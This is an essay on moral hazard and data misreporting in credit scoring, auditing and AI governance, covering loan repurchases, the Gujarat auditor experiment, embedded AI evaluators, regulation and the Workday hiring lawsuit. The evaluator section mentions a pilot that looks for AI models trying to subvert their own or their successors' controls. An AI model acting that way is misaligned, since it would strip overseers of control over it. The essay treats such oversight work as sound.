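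Most American home loans escape the rule. It exempts "qualified residential mortgages", which must meet standards for loan terms and for checking the borrower's income. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac comply through their own guarantees while the government controls them. In 2018 a federal appeals court also exempted the managers of certain pools of corporate loans, reasoning that they buy the loans on the open market and never hold them before securitization.

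Commercial mortgages offer a better test because many of them have no exemption. Furfine (2020), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, found that after the rule took effect, securitized commercial mortgages had higher interest rates and looked safer, because they were smaller relative to the property's value and backed by more income to cover the payments. But these are all hard information, which investors could already see, so the finding doesn't establish that lenders also learned more about the things investors could not see.

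Demiroglu and James (2012) come closer to that question in *How Important Is Having Skin in the Game?*, which uses securities from before the rule. Losses were lower when the lender that made the loans was affiliated with the company that pooled or serviced them, especially if the loans had little documentation, because a lender's private knowledge should matter most there. However, the companies chose these arrangements themselves, and careful lenders may have been more willing to keep a stake.

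Risk retention leaves part of the losses with the sponsor, which may be several steps away from whoever entered the data. A car dealer who inflates a borrower's income still gets paid when the car sells. Retention gives the sponsor more reason to catch the dealer, but that helps only if the sponsor can detect the false income. In commercial mortgages, the sponsor can also pass the first-loss slice to a specialist investor, who then has an incentive to examine the loans.

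### Buying back misreported loans

Repurchase liability specifically targets false entries. A lender that sells a loan promises that the facts in the file are true, and if they are false, the buyer can make the lender buy the loan back. The lender then bears the whole loss on that loan rather than 5 percent of it.

These promises were common before the crisis, and so were false entries. McCoy and Wachter (2017) argue in *Representations and Warranties: Why They Did Not Stop the Crisis* that the promises gave investors false comfort. Many lenders had little capital and were out of business by the time the claims arrived, so the threat of buybacks was too weak during the boom. Afterwards, surviving lenders feared buybacks so much that they turned away sound borrowers.

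Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have since limited lenders' liability. For loans sold from 2013 on, they generally release the lender from many of its promises after 36 months of on-time payments, but not from those about fraud. Fannie Mae's Day 1 Certainty program, launched in 2016, can remove part of the liability as soon as the loan is sold.

Under Fannie Mae's Day 1 Certainty, the lender orders a report on the applicant's income, employment or assets from an approved data vendor such as Equifax, which holds payroll records supplied by employers. Fannie Mae's underwriting software, Desktop Underwriter, compares the report with the application. If it validates the income, Fannie Mae gives up its right to make the lender buy back the loan because the income was wrong. The lender must still resolve contradictions it knows about, and a validated income doesn't protect it if the file omits a second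 mortgage.

Having a vendor check a borrower's income against payroll records should reduce misreporting by brokers and loan officers, who can alter a payslip much more easily than an employer's records. It also makes checking routine, whereas a loan buyer might otherwise check only a small sample of files. But the lender has less reason to question a figure once the vendor has confirmed it.

If the vendor's record is wrong, Fannie Mae, backed by taxpayers, bears the loss as guarantor unless its contract with the vendor lets it recover the money. The lender pays for the report and needs the vendor's record to match the application. If the lender can try several vendors and use whichever one validates the application, it can select favorable errors, just as it can select the higher of two credit scores.

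In the spring of 2022, a coding error at the data vendor Equifax produced wrong credit scores for about three weeks. The company said fewer than 300,000 people had their scores move by 25 points or more. That was an honest error in a different product, but a similar fault in payroll data could affect thousands of validated loans at once. Fannie Mae could guard against this by comparing a random sample of validated incomes with tax records and charging the vendor for discrepancies.

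### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors can face moral hazard too, particularly if the company they audit chooses and pays them. The best experiment on this problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors. These auditors measure the pollution in the plants' smoke and waste water and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client.

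Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers

- assigned the auditors at random,
- paid them a fixed fee from a central fund,
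- sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements, and
- in the second year, tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59 percent did according to the independent measurements. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as the car loans underwritten by people bunched just under 125 percent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. Their skill and equipment can't explain that difference, so the incentives must have mattered.

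The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The study is unusually valuable because it measured the effect on both the auditors' reports and the pollution that the audits were supposed to prevent.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so a regulator that copied only one of them might not get the same result. Random assignment also requires a supply of competent auditors who can replace one another. The repeated measurements worked because a second technician could put a probe in the same chimney soon after the first.

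More inspection doesn't always help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers doubled the rate of inspections at a random group of plants in Gujarat and chose the targets of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors had already been using their own judgment to find the extreme polluters, which the regulator was likely to punish, so the random visits mostly found smaller violations. This is consistent with the earlier inspection arithmetic, in which doubling the chance of discovery achieves little if a plant loses almost nothing when it is caught.

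Random checks could still tell a lender how common false entries are, even if it would catch more of them by targeting suspicious files.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun letting outside evaluators work in their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models.

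The next table compares the Gujarat reform with two of these arrangements. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and may differ for the other three assessors.

| | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
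| Who pays | A central fund | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce receives no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who decides on requests for more access | The regulator's rules | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can redact the public report | The plant cannot | Anthropic | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Neither evaluator depends on a fee from the company, a clear improvement on the old Gujarat system. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced models.

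But an evaluator can depend on a company for access as well as money. If METR publishes something damaging, Anthropic can decline to invite it back, just as a plant in Gujarat could once drop a strict auditor. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet they can't do the work without its permission. Having a regulator assign evaluators by lottery would remove that problem. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

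A company can redact much of the evidence behind an outside evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report from inside Anthropic, estimates that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it notes.

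The published terms also differ about what Anthropic may remove. EconoTimes says Anthropic can remove predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in them. METR says that for this assessment the company could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could say where a redaction affected its findings. Readers can then see that evidence is missing, but they can't check how METR interpreted it.

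Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so Anthropic supplied the data for an audit of its own work. By contrast, the technicians in Gujarat took their own measurements and didn't have to rely on the plant's records.

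Even so, the access revealed things that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may still have been true, since Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a company has some freedom in how it describes such a figure, and an evaluator who has read both versions can object to the wording.

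METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, on a more important question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to be invited back would have had reason to omit this. One published disagreement is encouraging, but it can't show what an evaluator would do if its findings threatened a major product.

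OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the program does not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and its first pilot lasts six weeks, from early December. The Apollo Research post *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls.

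Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious limit because a company may use a model in its own research long before customers see it. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see them.

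None of these arrangements yet gives the public an equivalent of the repeated measurements in Gujarat. A second evaluator with the same access could redo a random sample of the first one's work, even if neither could publish the underlying data. Without such a check, readers have to judge an evaluator mainly by its reputation.

### Simple models and targeted explanations

An auditor with full access may still not understand a model that combines hundreds of variables. A regulator could require lenders to use a formula simple enough to read. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares this rule with letting lenders use complex models while the regulator examines a simplified explanation of each one. In the paper, the explanation is a linear formula that approximates the full model using a few variables. The regulator decides how those variables should count and leaves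 everything else to the lender.

A simple formula gives the regulator complete control but predicts less accurately. A complex model keeps most of the accuracy, but its explanation may leave out some of the conflict between lender and regulator. Suppose simplifying the model would add 9 units of prediction error from the regulator's point of view, while the hidden part of the conflict would add 4. The regulator should then allow the complex model, but if the hidden part added 12, it should require the simple formula.

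The choice of explanation matters because lenders and regulators may disagree about only a few variables. Blattner and colleagues use the example of a home-equity line of credit, a loan facility secured on the borrower's house. Imagine that having one raises the chance of repayment by 2 percentage points in good years and lowers it by 10 in bad years. If one year in ten is bad, its average effect is

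0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8 points,

so a lender interested in average results counts it slightly in the applicant's favor. A regulator worried about a crash wants to count it heavily against the applicant. An explanation based on past defaults would miss this disagreement, even if past defaults accounted for most of the score.

Blattner and colleagues then simulated both policies with credit bureau data. They built a complex credit score from more than 500 variables on over 200,000 borrowers. In one exercise, the regulator wanted to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority and non-minority applicants.

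| What the regulator requires | Approval gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
| A simple formula | About 3.5 |
| A complex model with a general explanation | 0.9 |
| A complex model with an explanation aimed at group differences | Close to 0 |

The simple formula also predicted defaults considerably worse than the complex models did, so in this exercise the rule that sounds most transparent was worse for both the lender and the regulator. This exercise concerned discrimination. A second exercise, in which the regulator worried about a bad economy, is closer to moral hazard, and complex models with suitable explanations also did better than simple formulas there.

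This remedy applies to the model builder and the deployer, and it works only if the regulator knows where their interests conflict with its own. For the German banks, the regulator would need to examine the forecasts for the safest borrowers, where a low estimate saved the most capital. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the true relationship between the data and the outcome. A targeted explanation can show how much weight a model gives to income, but it can't show whether a broker made up the income figure.

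### A phone-based score in Kenya

Lenders can also design scores that are harder for the people who supply the data to game. Digital lenders in Kenya and elsewhere judge applicants who have no credit history by how they use their phones. But someone who learns that frequent callers get larger loans can make more calls. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested a way to counter this in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

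The researchers recruited about 1,500 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded aspects of their phone use. They first offered participants money to change particular habits, which revealed how hard each was to change. They then built formulas that predicted a characteristic such as income while giving less weight to habits people could change easily. Finally, they paid participants according to what a formula predicted about them, to give them a reason to game it. Only some participants learned how the formula worked.

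A formula that accounted for gaming predicted better than an ordinary formula when participants knew how it worked. This is stronger evidence than the theory of manipulable data alone, because real people chose how to respond. It also suggests that a lender can reveal how its score works without making the score useless.

The protection has a price when nobody games the score, because underweighting a habit then throws away useful information. In the earlier theoretical example, the cautious weight of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.25 on ungamed data, and a weight of 1 would produce none. If everyone responds to the score, the errors are 0.375 and 2. Where p is the chance that applicants learn the formula, the cautious weight has the lower expected error if

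0.25(1 − p) + 0.375p < 2p,

which is true when p is above about 13 percent. A lender that is confident of keeping its formula secret might reasonably prefer the ordinary one. A lender whose brokers can run unlimited scoring trials probably shouldn't.

The participants in Kenya gamed for small payments over a short period, and they had to change their own behavior. A broker with hundreds of customers has more to gain from learning which habits count, and could teach them all the same trick. Someone could also write an app that makes the calls automatically. Faking a habit would then become easier, and the lender would have to measure again how hard it is.

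## How current rules divide responsibility for automated decisions

A lender has little reason to pay for a score that is harder to game, or for a stricter auditor, unless it bears the losses or a rule requires it to. In the US mortgage market, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have written AI requirements into their contracts with lenders, and a federal rule covers software that estimates house values. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies that build or use AI, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. The table shows the main duties under each as of early December 2026.

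| Rule and date | Data supplier | Model builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac's AI requirements (since March 3, 2026) | No direct duty | No direct duty, but lenders must oversee vendors | Monitor and audit its AI; compensate Freddie Mac for losses from its use |
| Fannie Mae's AI letter (since August 6, 2026) | No direct duty | No direct duty, but lenders must oversee vendors | Keep written policies; disclose its use of AI on request |
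| US rule on automated valuation (since October 1, 2025) | No direct duty | No direct duty | Guard against data manipulation and conflicts of interest; test random samples |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring and for life and health insurance (from December 2, 2027) | No duty for applicants or brokers | Manage risks, check training data, test and document the system | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, check the input data it controls |
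| EU Product Liability Directive (due in national law by December 9, 2026) | Liable only if its data service is a defective part of the product | Pay for injury or property damage that a defect causes | Usually none, unless it substantially modifies the product |

Fraud law, rather than any of these rules, directly punishes an applicant, broker or car dealer for supplying false data. A knowingly false statement on a US mortgage application can be a federal crime. But prosecutors have to prove that the person knew it was false, which would be difficult if a loan officer revised an estimate of living costs until the loan passed but sincerely believed the revisions.

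### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) gave lenders three months to prepare for its AI requirements. According to *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, lenders must look for ways their AI systems could be attacked, monitor them for bias and declining performance, and arrange internal and external audits. Senior managers must approve the lender's AI policies. The lender must also indemnify Freddie Mac against losses and legal liability from the lender's use of AI.

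This indemnity is broader than a promise to buy back misreported loans. It could, for example, cover a legal claim over something a lender's chatbot told a borrower.

Fannie Mae's letter *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires written policies that someone at the lender owns and reviews every year, and it contains no indemnity. If a vendor uses AI on the lender's behalf, the lender must manage the risks in a way that is "no less protective" than the letter's requirements.

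Vendors therefore have no direct duty to either company, but lenders have a reason to impose one by contract. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* (2025) expects lenders to demand contractual proof that a vendor's product complies. A large bank can probably get such terms, but a small lender may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Ncontracts' *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (2026) says that a mid-sized lender may have two or three dozen vendors to examine. It also says that Freddie Mac has not defined artificial intelligence, so a lender and its vendor may disagree about which products count. KPMG and Ncontracts both sell help with compliance, so they have a reason to make compliance sound difficult.

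Two of Freddie Mac's requirements come close to addressing misreporting. National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance* reports that lenders must separate responsibilities to prevent conflicts of interest. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* adds that they must assess threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and adversarial inputs (entries designed to mislead it). A broker who inflates an income until the software accepts it is arguably supplying an adversarial input. But a lender could easily treat this as a rule about hackers and continue to let loan officers who earn commission enter incomes.

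The requirements also do not stop a lender from submitting the higher of two credit scores, which both companies allow.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also build models, and most lenders use their underwriting software. The requirements they set for lenders do not apply to them as model builders. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Risk Management* (2022), guidance from their regulator, FHFA, covers the AI they use and warns that models built on incomplete or unrepresentative data can lead to costly decisions. A lender that has to answer for its vendors' models still can't inspect the rules inside Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software.

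No American rule makes the model responsible. The SAFE Act requires mortgage loan officers to hold a licence, but does not require one for an AI loan officer. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that other laws and regulators still require a person to be responsible.

### Models that estimate house values

During the mortgage boom, appraisers had clients to please. Replacing the appraiser with an automated valuation model, which estimates a house's value from sales and property records, removes that pressure, but the lender that chooses the model may still want a high estimate because it can make a loan possible.

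Six federal agencies adopted a rule on models that estimate home values in 2024, 14 years after Congress ordered them to in the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule applies when a lender uses such a model to decide on a loan secured by a borrower's main home, and when a company that issues mortgage securities uses one for certain decisions. These lenders and issuers must have controls that give them high confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with laws against discrimination.

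The agencies let each company design its own controls. Suppose a lender runs three valuation models on every house and keeps the highest estimate, which creates the same bias as choosing the higher credit score. A strict lender would forbid this in its policies, but the rule does not specifically prohibit it.

The requirement to test random samples is the most promising part of the rule. Many houses sell within months of a valuation, so a lender can compare estimates with sale prices much sooner than it can compare credit scores with defaults. But the lender may do the testing itself, whereas the technicians who checked pollution auditors in Gujarat were independent of both the auditor and the plant.

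The party that makes the decision is responsible for controlling the model it uses. If Freddie Mac uses its own model to decide that a loan needs no appraisal, Freddie Mac must have controls on that model, and the lender does not have to check it. This is sensible because the lender could not test the model.

### Builders and deployers in European law

The EU AI Act places most duties on the model's builder, which it calls the provider. High-risk systems under the Act include those that score people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, monitor its performance after sale, and design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. A deployer also becomes the provider if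 it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system or sells it under its own name.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and report serious problems. Those that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Deployers that control the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This is a weak protection against misreporting, because an applicant's stated income is relevant to a loan decision even if it is false.

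Record-keeping could help more. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and banks must keep them with the records that financial rules require. But a lender that deleted its logs after six months could not make the comparison that researchers made at the European bank, between repeated scoring trials and a full year of defaults.

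The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed these duties by 16 months to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028. Under the transition rules, a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A builder could therefore avoid the cost of compliance by postponing an improvement, much as S&P delayed updates to its rating model for business reasons.

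Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, but the money does not go to the person the system misjudged.

The Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the builder was careless. Because it can be difficult to see what a builder did, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order. The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

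But the Directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses or discrimination by themselves. A patient hurt because defective software ended her care too early might have a claim under it, while an applicant wrongly refused a loan would not. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue careless users or builders of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Loan applicants still have rights under other laws, including those on data protection, consumer credit and discrimination.

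### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether job applicants can sue the builder of a screening tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. His main claim is that its tools disadvantage older, Black and disabled applicants. This discrimination case is also relevant to moral hazard because a rejected applicant bears the loss and can't see which company caused it.

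US employment law covers employers and their "agents", meaning people or firms that act on their behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let a case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as its customers' agent. According to the complaint, Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

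In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the group includes only people whose applications went through Workday AI features that an employer had turned on. The court treats screening on an employer's own criteria as the employer's act.

On June 22, 2026, in the latest ruling on the vendor's own liability, the judge rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. She held that the law makes Workday directly responsible for its own part in hiring (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also found that the claims were sufficiently connected to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. In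 July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a separate ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and not to let the other claims proceed as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

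Workday says it made none of the decisions and that each customer switches on and configures the tools. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence in Workday's favor, because most job applications end that way with or without AI. A more informative test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after those employers turned the features on.

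That comparison may be hard to make. Workday says the data the applicants' lawyers obtained do not include age. Strydom reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data sit in separate accounts that Workday may not freely access. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one tool secret, because Workday's lawyers had prepared the data and used the results to give legal advice. Employers that use the tool may therefore never see those tests.

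Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* defends the judge's approach. An agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, but employers can't inspect Workday's formulas, and this is the hardest part of the argument. Chang answers that an employer keeps enough control if it can switch off a feature, override a result or end the contract. If recruiters almost never override a recommendation, the vendor should be as responsible as if its software had rejected the applicant by itself. By that test, the officers at the Chinese lender were clearly making their own decisions, because they often overrode the AI system.

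California has already adopted similar language in regulations that took effect in October 2025. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who uses an automated system to carry out the employer's traditional functions. Federal enforcement has weakened, however, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's matter more. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in January 2025, and an executive order that April directed agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but affect groups unequally.

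### Who should be liable

The deployer chooses the cut-off, decides who may enter data and can refuse to act on a bad result. The European bank, for example, could have taken data entry away from officers who earned a bonus on loan volume. The wide differences among fintech lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program suggest that a deployer's checks matter. The person harmed also usually knows which lender or employer made the decision, but may never have heard of the vendor.

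A deployer may be unable to find a flaw in the model at a reasonable cost. Suppose a flaw will cause $5,000 of harm at each of 1,000 lenders. Testing for it would cost each lender $20,000, while the builder could prevent it everywhere for $1 million. If only the lenders are liable, each will skip the test and accept the $5,000 risk. If the builder is liable, it has a strong reason to spend $1 million to avoid paying $5 million. Lenders could ask for this liability in their contracts, but a builder with few competitors can refuse.

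Chang sees indemnity contracts as the natural way to adjust liability after the law has assigned it, and notes that staffing agencies have long been liable as agents without ruining their industry. But if an employer agrees to cover all of a vendor's legal costs, the vendor has less reason to test its product. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, advises employers to review indemnity terms and their rights to audit the vendor, since employers will probably remain targets for lawsuits however the case against Workday ends.

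If the builder were liable for everything, a lender could charge its software vendor for every bad loan and would have little reason to check a borrower's income.

Sharing each loss equally may not help either. For example, bad decisions might cost $100 per application if neither the builder nor the lender takes care. Taking care would cost each of them $30 and reduce the loss by $40, so both should do it. But if they split all losses equally, each would save only $20 by spending $30, so neither would take care.

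A better rule would make a careless party pay the whole loss when the other has been careful. If the lender is careful, the builder can spend $30 on care and pay half of the remaining $20 loss, for a total of $40, or do nothing and pay $60. Taking care is now cheaper, and the lender faces the same choice. But a court can apply this rule only if it can tell who was careless, so duties to keep logs and disclose evidence are valuable even when they don't decide who pays.

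### When the responsible party can't pay

Liability also loses its effect if the responsible company has too little money. Suppose that a small vendor owns $2 million and its product has a 10 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm. Spending $1 million would remove an expected loss of

0.1 × $50 million = $5 million.

But the vendor can lose only the $2 million it has, so its expected loss is 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000. It won't spend the $1 million unless it has another reason to.

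The law can let the victim collect the whole loss from any responsible party, as the Product Liability Directive does when several companies are liable for the same damage. A wealthy company then has a reason to choose solvent partners and check their work. This does not help if the only liable company cannot pay. A lender's indemnity to Freddie Mac, like a promise to buy back bad loans, covers losses only to the extent that the lender can pay.

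Compulsory insurance would guarantee some compensation, and an insurer that expected to pay for a vendor's mistakes would want to inspect the vendor's work. But insurance also gives the vendor less reason to be careful, so the insurer would need to make the vendor bear part of each loss or charge it more if it had a bad record. The risk would be hard to price for a new kind of AI system with few recorded losses.

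### When checklists replace care

Fannie Mae can verify that a lender has a policy and a named owner for it much more easily than it can verify that the lender takes care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort predicts that a lender required to prove it has the right documents may put more work into them, perhaps at the expense of examining suspicious files. Cooley describes Freddie Mac's more detailed requirements as an "operational checklist". Countrywide had quality reviewers, but many poor loans still reached Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

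Checklists have an advantage over liability, though, because a regulator can enforce them before anyone is hurt. A bad mortgage may take years to default, by which time the manager who approved the software may have left. Written records can also show later what that manager knew. Joe Sorbello of Lender Toolkit, a mortgage software firm, told National Mortgage News that Freddie Mac's rules would lead lenders to ask their vendors the right questions.

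A requirement to measure results would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. For example, if lenders had to report how often the incomes they recorded exceeded those in tax records, they would have trouble reducing that rate without changing who enters the figures or how those people are paid.
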